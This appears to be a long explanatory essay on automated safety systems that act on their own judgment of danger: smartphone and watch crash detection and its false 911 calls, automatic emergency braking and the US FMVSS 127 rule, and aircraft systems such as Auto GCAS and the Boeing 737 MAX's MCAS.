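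Dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, which has four ski areas, received 71 automatic calls from skiers in one December weekend, none of them an emergency. Eastman, in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*, gives the county's monthly totals as 111 in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. Part of that rise probably reflects more people skiing. Steamboat Pilot's *Skiers and riders might be calling 911 without even knowing* reports up to 40 calls on a busy snow day in Routt County, compared with 12 to 15 a day the previous winter, when most came from watches. In Japan, fire departments in Nagano counted 276 false calls, Semafor reports.

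A false call has little effect on skiers, many of whom never learn that they made one. But dispatchers have to call back, and if nobody answers, a deputy or the ski patrol goes looking. In Cook County, Minnesota, where one dispatcher works at a time, 155 false calls took nearly 30 hours, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. That is an average of about 12 minutes per call.

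Needless automatic calls also delay help for other callers. Summit County handles emergency calls in the order they arrive, and operators there often had to put real emergencies on hold. On the Sunday that Richtel visited, 11 of the 30 calls before noon were crash notifications. They kept coming while staff dealt with a 78-year-old driver who was struggling to breathe. The harm from acting needlessly, C in the threshold formula, falls mainly on people who neither bought the device nor set its threshold. Trina Dummer, who ran the centre, told Richtel that if Apple wanted the feature, it should set up its own call centre.

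### What Apple changed, and what dispatchers changed

Apple revised the software several times. MacRumors (2023) reports changes in iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2, both from late 2022. In January, Apple sent four people to watch Summit County's dispatchers for a day. MacRumors' *iOS 16.4 Further Optimizes iPhone 14's Crash Detection After False 911 Calls* (2023) describes another update that spring, for which Apple gave no details. Apple also lengthened the second stage of the countdown from 10 seconds, the figure in an older version of its instructions, to 30, so the device now calls for help 40 seconds after an unanswered crash alert begins, up from 20. This gives a skier who feels the alert more time to take off a glove and respond, but it doesn't help one who never notices it.

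It is hard to tell how well these changes worked. January's count in Summit County was higher than December's, but many owners had not yet installed the updates. Three years later, a deputy in Boise County said dispatchers there might get 20 calls a day in peak season, most of them false, according to Newser's *Smartwatch Calls 911 for Injured Hiker* (2025). That county has no published count from before the changes for comparison, and far more people now own these devices. False calls have not stopped, but the rate per skier could have fallen a lot. Many centres could not answer the question from their own records. Durango's, for example, does not sort calls by source.

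Dispatchers adapted too. In late December 2022, the sheriff of Grand County, Colorado, told operators to ignore crash notifications from the slopes if nobody was on the line. He reasoned that none of these calls had been real emergencies so far, and that a skier who falls usually has someone nearby to phone for help. He was probably right about busy ski slopes, but ignoring silent calls undermines a feature meant to call for help when the phone's owner doesn't respond.

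Dismissing a crash alert because nobody else has reported an accident can be dangerous. On 14 May 2026, dispatchers received a crash alert from a park in Boulder, Colorado. They got no other calls, and the hikers and climbers whom responders spoke to nearby had not seen or heard anything. An off-duty rescuer climbing in the area found a man dead in a gully, according to Boulder County's *Male Found Deceased in Gully on 2nd Flatiron* (2026). He may have been climbing alone. Without the alert, nobody would have been looking for him, though an earlier arrival might not have saved him.

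Responders who doubt automatic messages from one feature can also come to doubt those from another. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that in July 2025 about ten rural Colorado counties each received around ten unfounded satellite texts from iPhones, with wording such as "Trapped by fire". One sheriff sent a full team 40 minutes up a dirt road. The head of the state's search and rescue association said that teams would still respond to such messages, but that their response might be "more measured".

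### What the rescues show

Many rescues are well documented. In June 2026 an iPhone alert led searchers in Washington State to two people trapped in a vehicle about 250 feet (76 metres) down a cliff, according to KIRO 7's *Two stuck 250ft down Pierce County cliffside* (2026). The same month a watch called 911 for a driver trapped on a steep embankment in Oregon (KLCC, *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene*, 2026). Heisler's *Apple Watch SOS Feature Helps Save A Man Who Was Knocked Unconscious* (2026) describes a mountain biker whom responders reached with the help of his watch. An automatic call is most likely to matter in cases like this, because an unconscious person can't phone anyone.

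Such stories show that the devices sometimes work as intended, but not how often they do or what would have happened without them. The injured hiker in Newser's report, who fell down a rocky slope in Colorado in 2025, heard his watch counting down and tapped the button to call immediately. He was conscious, his phone still worked, and he walked part of the way to meet his rescuers. He said he wasn't sure the watch had saved his life.

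The stories are also a selected sample, because Apple publicises rescues and missed falls rarely make the news. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Apple Watch SOS Success Story* (2026) covers one such rescue, but a reader's comment below it describes a family's panic after a phone slid off a car's centre console and reported an accident. A spin instructor in London told Richtel that her watch regularly mistook her classes for accidents but did nothing when she fell hard while running for a bus.

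Controlled trials would be better evidence, but most existing ones measure the wrong outcomes for this purpose. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review of systems in hospitals and care homes, found no confirmation that detectors reduce falls or the resulting injuries. A device that responds after a fall can hardly be expected to reduce either. Its benefit would show up in how long people lie on the floor before help arrives and how many recover.

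## Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is designed to prevent accidents, whereas watches and phones call for help after one. The system monitors the road ahead and applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough or at all. In 2019, US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving cars and light trucks, which killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000. These figures come from *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that will make AEB compulsory on new light vehicles. Rear-end crashes are so common that researchers can measure how many of them AEB prevents. Needless braking is much harder to count, because police rarely hear of it.

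### Tracking an obstacle

A car's radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to an object, and its change in frequency gives how fast the gap is closing. Radar works in the dark, but it is poor at identifying objects, and a steel plate in the road can also return a strong echo. Cameras identify objects better. Software trained on images recognises a car or a person and estimates which lane they are in, though it judges distance less precisely and needs light. Many cars combine the two sensors to track each object and predict whether it will be in the car's path.

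The camera and radar both become less reliable with distance. Honda told NHTSA that a distant object covers few of the camera's pixels and looks blurred, and that small errors in combining camera and radar data matter more at long range. The system may then mistake a vehicle in the next lane for one in the car's own lane.

The main measure of urgency is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed:

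time to collision = distance / closing speed

Suppose a car is doing 100 km/h and a lorry 28 metres ahead is doing 80. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. If the lorry is standing still, the time to collision is 1 second.

The formula can be badly wrong when the vehicle in front is braking. In one of NHTSA's tests, two cars travel 12 metres apart at 80 km/h until the one in front brakes at half the acceleration of gravity. Just before it brakes, the gap is not closing, so the formula gives an infinite time to collision, but the cars would collide about 2.2 seconds later if the following car did not respond. A good system therefore also estimates how hard the vehicle in front is braking.

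As the time to collision shrinks, the system typically warns the driver, then brakes partially, then brakes fully. The warning has to come early because the driver needs time to react. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs a warning about 90 metres before reaching a stationary car. Many drivers at that distance have already seen the car and are about to slow down or change lanes.

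Partial braking does little harm if the system is wrong. Half a second of braking at 3 m/s² reduces the speed by about 5 km/h, and it alerts a distracted driver more forcefully than a beep. Full braking is the last resort, and in most cars the driver can override it by steering or pressing the accelerator firmly.

### Why a fast car must brake early

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. Dividing that distance by v gives the time to collision at which braking must begin:

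last moment to brake = v / 2a

A driver can also avoid a stationary car by swerving around it. If the car has to move sideways by a distance s, and accelerates sideways at a rate b, then

last moment to swerve = √(2s / b)

The second formula does not include speed. The table assumes braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and a swerve of 1.8 metres at 5 m/s².

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve |
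|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 0.52 s before impact | 0.85 s before impact |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 0.87 s | 0.85 s |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.74 s | 0.85 s |
| 130 km/h | 81 m | 2.26 s | 0.85 s |

At 30 km/h the system can still stop in time if it waits until the driver can no longer steer clear. By then a collision is almost certain, so the system is unlikely to brake needlessly. At 100 km/h it must brake fully about 0.9 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve. Unless the car also monitors the driver, it can hardly tell at that moment whether the driver is about to overtake or is reading a text message. In the threshold formula, the probability of danger when the car has to act is therefore lower at 100 km/h than at 30 km/h.

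Waiting for certainty, however, leaves the car less distance to brake. If the car in the example waits until swerving is impossible, it starts braking 24 metres from the obstacle and hits it at just over 70 km/h.

This simplified calculation assumes a dry road, a stationary obstacle, an empty lane to swerve into, and brakes and steering that take full effect at once. It also allows no time for sensing and ignores the second half of the swerve, when the driver has to straighten the car. It finds that the last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve coincide at about 49 km/h. The parts supplier Bosch told NHTSA that this happens at around 30 km/h. Small delays could explain the difference. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds longer than the steering to take effect, the calculated speed would drop to about 32 km/h. By either estimate, the conflict arises at ordinary driving speeds.

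### What the crash records show

The largest studies come from PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs PARTS and analyses the data. The January 2025 study matched the equipment of 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million crash reports. According to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles.

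PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025), covers injuries, using data on the same 98 million vehicles and police reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023. Of these vehicles, 7.7 million had been in a crash, including 2.1 million in the types of crash that the features should prevent.

The researchers did not know how much people drove each car, so they could not just compare crash rates. They used quasi-induced exposure, a method that compares the crashes a feature should prevent with a type of crash it should not affect. For example, if cars without AEB have 100 front-to-rear crashes for every 100 crashes of the unaffected type, and cars with AEB have 51, AEB appears to prevent 49% of front-to-rear crashes. Cars that people drive more should have more of both types, so differences in mileage largely cancel out. The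 researchers also considered differences in drivers, vehicles, roads and weather.

| Equipment | Type of crash | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Front-to-rear | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Frontal, with a person outside a vehicle | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning | Single car leaves the road | Not significant | Not significant |
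| Lane departure warning and steering assistance | Single car leaves the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |

For pedestrian AEB, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because people often don't report crashes without one. The estimate for fatal or serious pedestrian crashes was 10.0%, but there were too few of these crashes to show whether the system works better or worse in severe crashes.

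A reduction of about half in front-to-rear crashes is strong evidence that AEB works. The studies recorded whether a car was built with AEB, not whether it was on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had turned it off, the effect of a working system is larger than 49%. But the studies measured only how often cars struck the vehicle in front, so if a car braked needlessly and another car hit it from behind, the crash would not count against AEB. Carmakers took part in the analysis of their own products, although NHTSA helped lead it.

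The much smaller reduction for pedestrians has several plausible causes. A pedestrian can step out suddenly, leaving less time to brake, and 77% of pedestrian deaths in the US happen in the dark. When NHTSA tested six cars with a dummy walking along the road, the Nissan Pathfinder avoided it at up to 50 km/h in daylight but did not avoid it at any tested speed in the dark, even with its high beams on. The Toyota Corolla avoided the dummy in every pedestrian test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, estimates that pedestrian AEB prevents 25% to 27% of pedestrian crashes, about three times the PARTS figure. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom a system designed for pedestrians may not recognise.

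### Is a warning enough?

PARTS could not compare warnings alone with warnings plus braking, because every car in the November study that had AEB also had a collision warning, and few newer models had only the warning. IIHS told NHTSA that in its own research, cars with a warning had significantly fewer rear-end crashes for three of the five carmakers studied. It estimates that AEB reduces these crashes by 50%. Warnings therefore seem to help, but less consistently than AEB.

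The lane features in the table allow a closer comparison within one study. A warning alone did not significantly reduce crashes in which a car left the road, but a warning combined with steering assistance did. The likely reason is that a warning still depends on the driver, who has only a second or two to respond. This also applies to braking, though the difference may not be the same size, because drifting off the road is a different mistake from failing to brake.

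A warning is still useful at high speed, where automatic emergency braking may start too late to avoid a crash by itself. Bosch says it adds little below 30 km/h because the brakes can prevent the collision without the driver. Volkswagen also argued that warnings at those speeds would produce many false alarms, and asked NHTSA to require them only above 30 km/h. NHTSA kept the minimum at 10 km/h, mainly to protect pedestrians. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, supported early warnings but insisted that they never delay the braking.

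### Unexpected braking

Unlike a needless beep, needless braking can endanger the people in the car behind. The best-documented American case involves Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022 after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) put the number of cars at about 416,000 and listed no crashes or injuries. In a letter to Tesla on 4 May, NHTSA (2022) said it had received 758 complaints.

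NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which lists 1,182 reports. By then the investigation covered 695,000 vehicles, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA found that the cars had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. It also noted that Tesla had released software updates in early 2022, and that reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

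NHTSA closed the investigation without a recall, but said it had not concluded that the cars were free of safety defects and reserved the right to act later.

The 1,182 reports amount to about one for every 590 vehicles. That is a minimum for actual incidents, because most drivers whose cars slow suddenly probably never write to a regulator. The software updates may explain the fall in reports, but owners may also have become used to the problem and stopped reporting it. The complaints described cars that slowed suddenly at higher speeds with a driver-assistance system on and nothing in the lane ahead, so some of the braking may have come from automatic cruise control rather than AEB.

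A separate investigation into "Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking" is also closed. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists 69 reports and shows that the investigation ran from 28 September 2023 to 18 December 2024.

Complaints can reveal a problem, but they aren't enough to calculate how often cars brake needlessly per kilometre. There is no equivalent of the PARTS studies for false alarms, so the benefits of AEB are much better known than its drawbacks.

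### What the American standard requires

Most new American cars already have AEB because of a voluntary agreement. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met the last target, for heavier pickups and vans. To qualify, a system only has to slow the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The vast majority of deaths and injuries in the crashes that NHTSA wants to prevent happen above 25 mph (40 km/h).

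Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is far stricter. NHTSA issued it in 2024 for vehicles of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds).

| Requirement | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which the system must warn and brake | 10 to 145 km/h | 10 to 73 km/h |
| Highest test speed at which it must avoid contact | 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | 65 km/h |
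| Light during the tests | Daylight | Daylight and darkness |

The car must also tell the driver when a fault or a blocked sensor prevents AEB from working as required.

Two tests check for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. It must not brake harder than a set limit in either. The tests are sensible choices because both scenes can confuse radar, but passing them is little evidence of how often a car brakes needlessly in traffic. A car that did so once in 10,000 kilometres would almost certainly pass. NHTSA also discussed requiring data storage as an alternative to these tests, and records from cars on the road could show how often needless braking happens.

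The standard also bars carmakers from installing a control whose only purpose is to disable AEB, except for law enforcement. Another setting may disable it as a side effect, such as a towing mode if AEB cannot work safely with a trailer. This prevents owners from switching AEB off after a few false activations, as many people do with smoke alarms. It also leaves a driver whose car often brakes needlessly with no simple remedy, which makes the rate of false activations more important.

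### The carmakers' objections

NHTSA's original proposal required automatic emergency braking to work at any speed above 10 km/h, with no upper limit. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, objected that NHTSA had no test for the highest speeds, so companies could not know what would count as compliance. It also warned that hard braking at very high speed could make a car unstable. Mitsubishi was concerned about the vehicle behind. Honda and Porsche expected more needless braking because the system would have to identify objects from farther away, and Volkswagen said that such errors become riskier as speed rises.

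NHTSA accepted some of this. It set the upper limits at 145 km/h for vehicles and 73 km/h for pedestrians, who can move in any direction and are harder to predict. Honda had suggested 135 km/h for vehicles and 88 km/h for pedestrians, so NHTSA's pedestrian limit was more lenient than Honda's. NHTSA also gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, instead of the three to four years it had first proposed.

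On the main technical point, NHTSA replied that many cars already do what it was asking for. Owner's manuals give a maximum AEB speed of 180 km/h for the 2022 Toyota Prius Prime and 200 km/h for the 2023 Hyundai Palisade. NHTSA also pointed out that above the test speeds, a car has to brake but does not have to avoid the crash.

In its worked example, a car travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity must start braking about 37 metres from a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. At that distance, the car is 1.66 seconds from when it would otherwise hit the vehicle. At 145 km/h, it is only 0.91 seconds away, and braking from the same distance slows it to 119 km/h at impact. NHTSA estimates that even this reduction in speed lowers the chance of a death from almost 20% to 6.8%.

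This answer is good for very high speeds. A car that brakes 0.91 seconds before impact barely pre-empts the driver, who in the earlier example could swerve until about 0.85 seconds before impact. The answer is less convincing for the test speeds, where the car must avoid contact altogether. To stop from 80 km/h, the car in NHTSA's example has to brake 1.66 seconds before impact, when an attentive driver still has time to steer around the obstacle. The carmakers' concern about needless braking is reasonable at these speeds, though they didn't say how often it happens either.

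The standard is demanding. In NHTSA's 2023 track tests, none of the six cars avoided contact in every test with a vehicle ahead. The Corolla came closest. It always stopped in time for a stationary target at up to 80 km/h, but in three of five runs at 80 km/h it hit a braking target, with an impact speed of about 5 km/h or less. The Hyundai Ioniq 5 approached a stationary target at 60 km/h and hit it at under 3 km/h, which suggests that braking slightly earlier would have prevented contact.

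Unlike the Hyundai, which might have needed only to brake slightly earlier, the BMW iX sometimes failed to respond at all. In four of 15 daylight runs at up to 50 km/h, it hit the stationary target at almost its original speed, although it stopped in the other 11. It avoided the target every time at up to 80 km/h when its regenerative braking, which slows the car by recharging the battery, was on the strongest setting.

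### The proposed delay

After carmakers petitioned for changes, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the warning-signal requirements, corrected an error in a pedestrian test and rejected the other requests. Brown explains in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure whether the standard would take effect and in what form.

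On 24 November 2026 NHTSA announced a proposal to delay its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years. The title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final, but NHTSA has only issued a notice of proposed rulemaking. The proposal would move the deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for major carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

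NHTSA says automatic emergency braking has improved less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. The lack of such data is the main gap in the evidence behind the 2024 rule.

In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the government is meanwhile speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

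In 2024, NHTSA estimated that the standard would prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million, mostly for software. A two-year delay would probably lose only part of that benefit, because NHTSA expected many models to comply before the deadline. The estimate depends on cars being able to meet the standard without too much needless braking, and the 2025 test results make that less certain than it seemed when NHTSA wrote the rule.

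## Aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

Some aircraft systems can take over steering at speeds where a wrong movement can be fatal. Automatic emergency braking, by comparison, can only slow a car, and in most cars the driver can override it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls fighter jets out of dives, and its manufacturer credits it with saving 13 pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, that crashed and killed all 346 people on board.

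### Why fighter pilots needed more than a warning

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which is called controlled flight into terrain. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, a common American fighter, to these crashes. Some of these pilots lose their sense of which way is up, and others faint because a hard turn drains the blood from their brain. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that found such a faint incapacitates a pilot for about 28 seconds.

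A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio three times. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

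Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the US Air Force's system was fully functional in the early 1990s, but that the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis left out flying hours, so it could not give accident rates. After adding them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 briefing by the NASA project manager, Skoog, counted seven crashes and five deaths since the project began that the system could have prevented.

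### How Auto GCAS predicts a crash

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a dive is poor evidence of danger. Auto GCAS instead keeps calculating whether the jet could still escape if a recovery began now. Skoog's briefing describes the process:

1. The jet's existing instruments supply its position, speed and orientation. The system needs no additional sensors.
2. The computer looks up the ground ahead on a stored digital map. It sorts the heights by distance and keeps the highest in each distance band, which gives a simple profile of the terrain.
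3. It simulates a recovery, starting with a short delay, followed by a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The simulation takes account of the jet's weight, load and available thrust.
4. It compares the simulated path with the terrain profile, adding a safety buffer for errors in the map, the navigation and the autopilot.
5. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the autopilot performs the recovery for real.

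The autopilot keeps control until the jet is on a collision-free course, then hands it back to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues call this a "latched" design. Without the latch, the system could release the controls as soon as the simulated recovery barely cleared the ground, while the jet was still diving.

The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre because engineers can check a single manoeuvre thoroughly and pilots already know it from training. A computer could calculate a better escape for each situation, such as turning away from a peak. Experimental versions for small drones, less agile aircraft and cargo aircraft choose from three or more manoeuvres.

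### Preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked the system's goals, and put preventing collisions last:

1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the jet or make it uncontrollable.
2. **Do not impede the pilot.** The system must leave pilots free to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. **Avoid collisions.**

The order fits the threshold formula. A needless 5 g pull near another aircraft could kill two pilots, so C, the harm from acting without need, is very high. The system should therefore act only when a crash is almost certain.

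The first goal also determines what happens when equipment fails. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation system that could make the autopilot roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate monitors therefore check whether components are still sending signals and whether their data are plausible. If a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS has failed, the recovery must not activate. It is also unavailable during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the jet is too slow or its nose is too high to recover safely.

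### Measuring a nuisance in seconds

To decide how late an automatic recovery should start, engineers had to know when pilots would start one themselves. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the anxiety rating showed whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

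Engineers expressed the results as "time available", the number of seconds left before even a maximum recovery would scrape the ground. They counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it started with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, which works badly because the height a jet loses in a given time depends on its speed and dive angle:

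height lost = speed × sin(dive angle) × time

At 900 km/h, a jet loses about 33 metres of height in 1.5 seconds in a 5-degree dive, and about 325 metres in a 60-degree dive. If a system always took control at the same height, a setting high enough for the steep dive would constantly interrupt low flying, and one suited to the shallow dive would act far too late in the steep one.

An acceptable recovery must start at the right time. According to Lyons and colleagues, it must also be aggressive, using much of the jet's ability to manoeuvre. A gentle recovery would have to start earlier, when the pilot could still have escaped with a harder pull. In Altunkaya and Özkol's mathematical version of both requirements, the jet should just reach the edge of the safety buffer at the lowest point of the recovery, and at least one control command should be at its permitted maximum until then.

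Waiting this long also gives the system better evidence that the pilot needs help. A pilot who has not pulled up with under 1.5 seconds left is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted, so inaction is a signal much like an unanswered countdown on a watch. A car at motorway speed has to brake earlier, when an alert driver may still be about to steer around the obstacle. A fighter pilot would usually escape with much the same pull-up as the system, so there is less to gain from giving the pilot more time to decide.

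The drawback is a small margin for error. In flight tests, crews began with at least 4 seconds available, then reduced this to 3, 2 and finally no less than 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. Shapiro reports 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures in the development programme that ended in 2010.

### How a pilot can overrule it

Pilots insisted on having the final say, so the test team at first let them override the autopilot completely. Skoog, quoted by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, said that an override of just 0.3 seconds made the jet lose hundreds more feet of altitude. Even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the jet below its minimum height. The testers concluded that letting pilots override the system completely would make it less protective.

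Pilots still have considerable control. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that include letting the pilot interrupt a recovery, start one manually and turn the system off. A manual start is useful to pilots who realize they are disoriented. Pilots can also switch from the normal mode to one with smaller buffers, which lets them fly lower with less protection. They can also help the autopilot during a recovery. In the 2016 rescue, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

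False alarms are especially harmful when pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms mattered most to their trust. The pilots also valued two arrow-shaped marks on the display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so that the recovery does not surprise them.

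Those marks could also encourage risk-taking, because they show pilots how much lower they can fly. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively. The system's designers estimated that it would have prevented up to 98% of past crashes of this kind, but they assumed that pilots would keep flying as they had before.

### The count of saves

By the latest count, automatic ground collision avoidance has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. At least one other save, in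 June 2020, involved an F-22, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

These saves are stronger evidence than most stories of watches that called for help. When an automatic recovery starts, the pilot has less than 1.5 seconds left to start one, so a crash was very likely without it, though some of these pilots might still have reacted at the last moment. Shapiro reports an Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16, and the count has passed that number. But the count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that were not needed, so an error rate cannot be calculated from it.

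The US Navy is following the Air Force. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the Navy's Super Hornet fighters already warn pilots about terrain, but that the Navy says automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades. Aviation Week reports that installation will begin on these jets and a related model, the Growler. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, describes successful tests of a similar system on older Hornets.

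### What MCAS was for

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to meet US rules that require the control column to get harder to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, when the wing loses much of its lift. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. When the angle of attack is high, meaning that the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle, the engine housings produce lift and push the nose up further. The pilot then needs less force on the column to keep raising the nose.

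The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, describe MCAS as a way to correct this handling. It operated only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were retracted and the angle of attack was high. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots adjust the same surface with thumb switches to "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column.

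*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House transportation committee, 2020) describes how the system became more powerful during development. At first it was only for high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move farther to have the same effect. The company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition.

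A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS on the 737 MAX. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. When a danger is rare, most alarms for it can be false, and airline pilots rarely fly by hand close to a stall with the flaps retracted. A very high reading was therefore quite likely to come from a broken sensor.

### Lion Air flight 610

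The first accident was the crash of Lion Air flight 610. The day before, mechanics in Bali had replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with a second-hand one. A repair shop in Florida had calibrated the replacement wrongly, so it read about 21 degrees too high (KNKT, 2019).

MCAS activated on the next flight, to Jakarta. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and landed safely. But they did not record some of what had happened, including their use of the switches. The aircraft took off again the next morning, 29 October 2018, with the same sensor.

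As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. Other alerts indicated that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Another alert should have appeared because the angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but a software error meant that it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

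Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It could move the stabiliser for about nine seconds at a time. The captain's thumb switches stopped and reversed the movement, but they also reset MCAS, which started again if the sensor still read too high five seconds after he released them. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each movement. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

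Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back hard stopped the stabiliser's motor from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because a pilot near a stall might be pulling back just when MCAS was supposed to work.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first accident, Boeing and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, told pilots to use the cut-out switches if the stabiliser moved the nose down by itself. Airlines kept flying the aircraft without a software fix. According to the House committee, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet if nothing changed.

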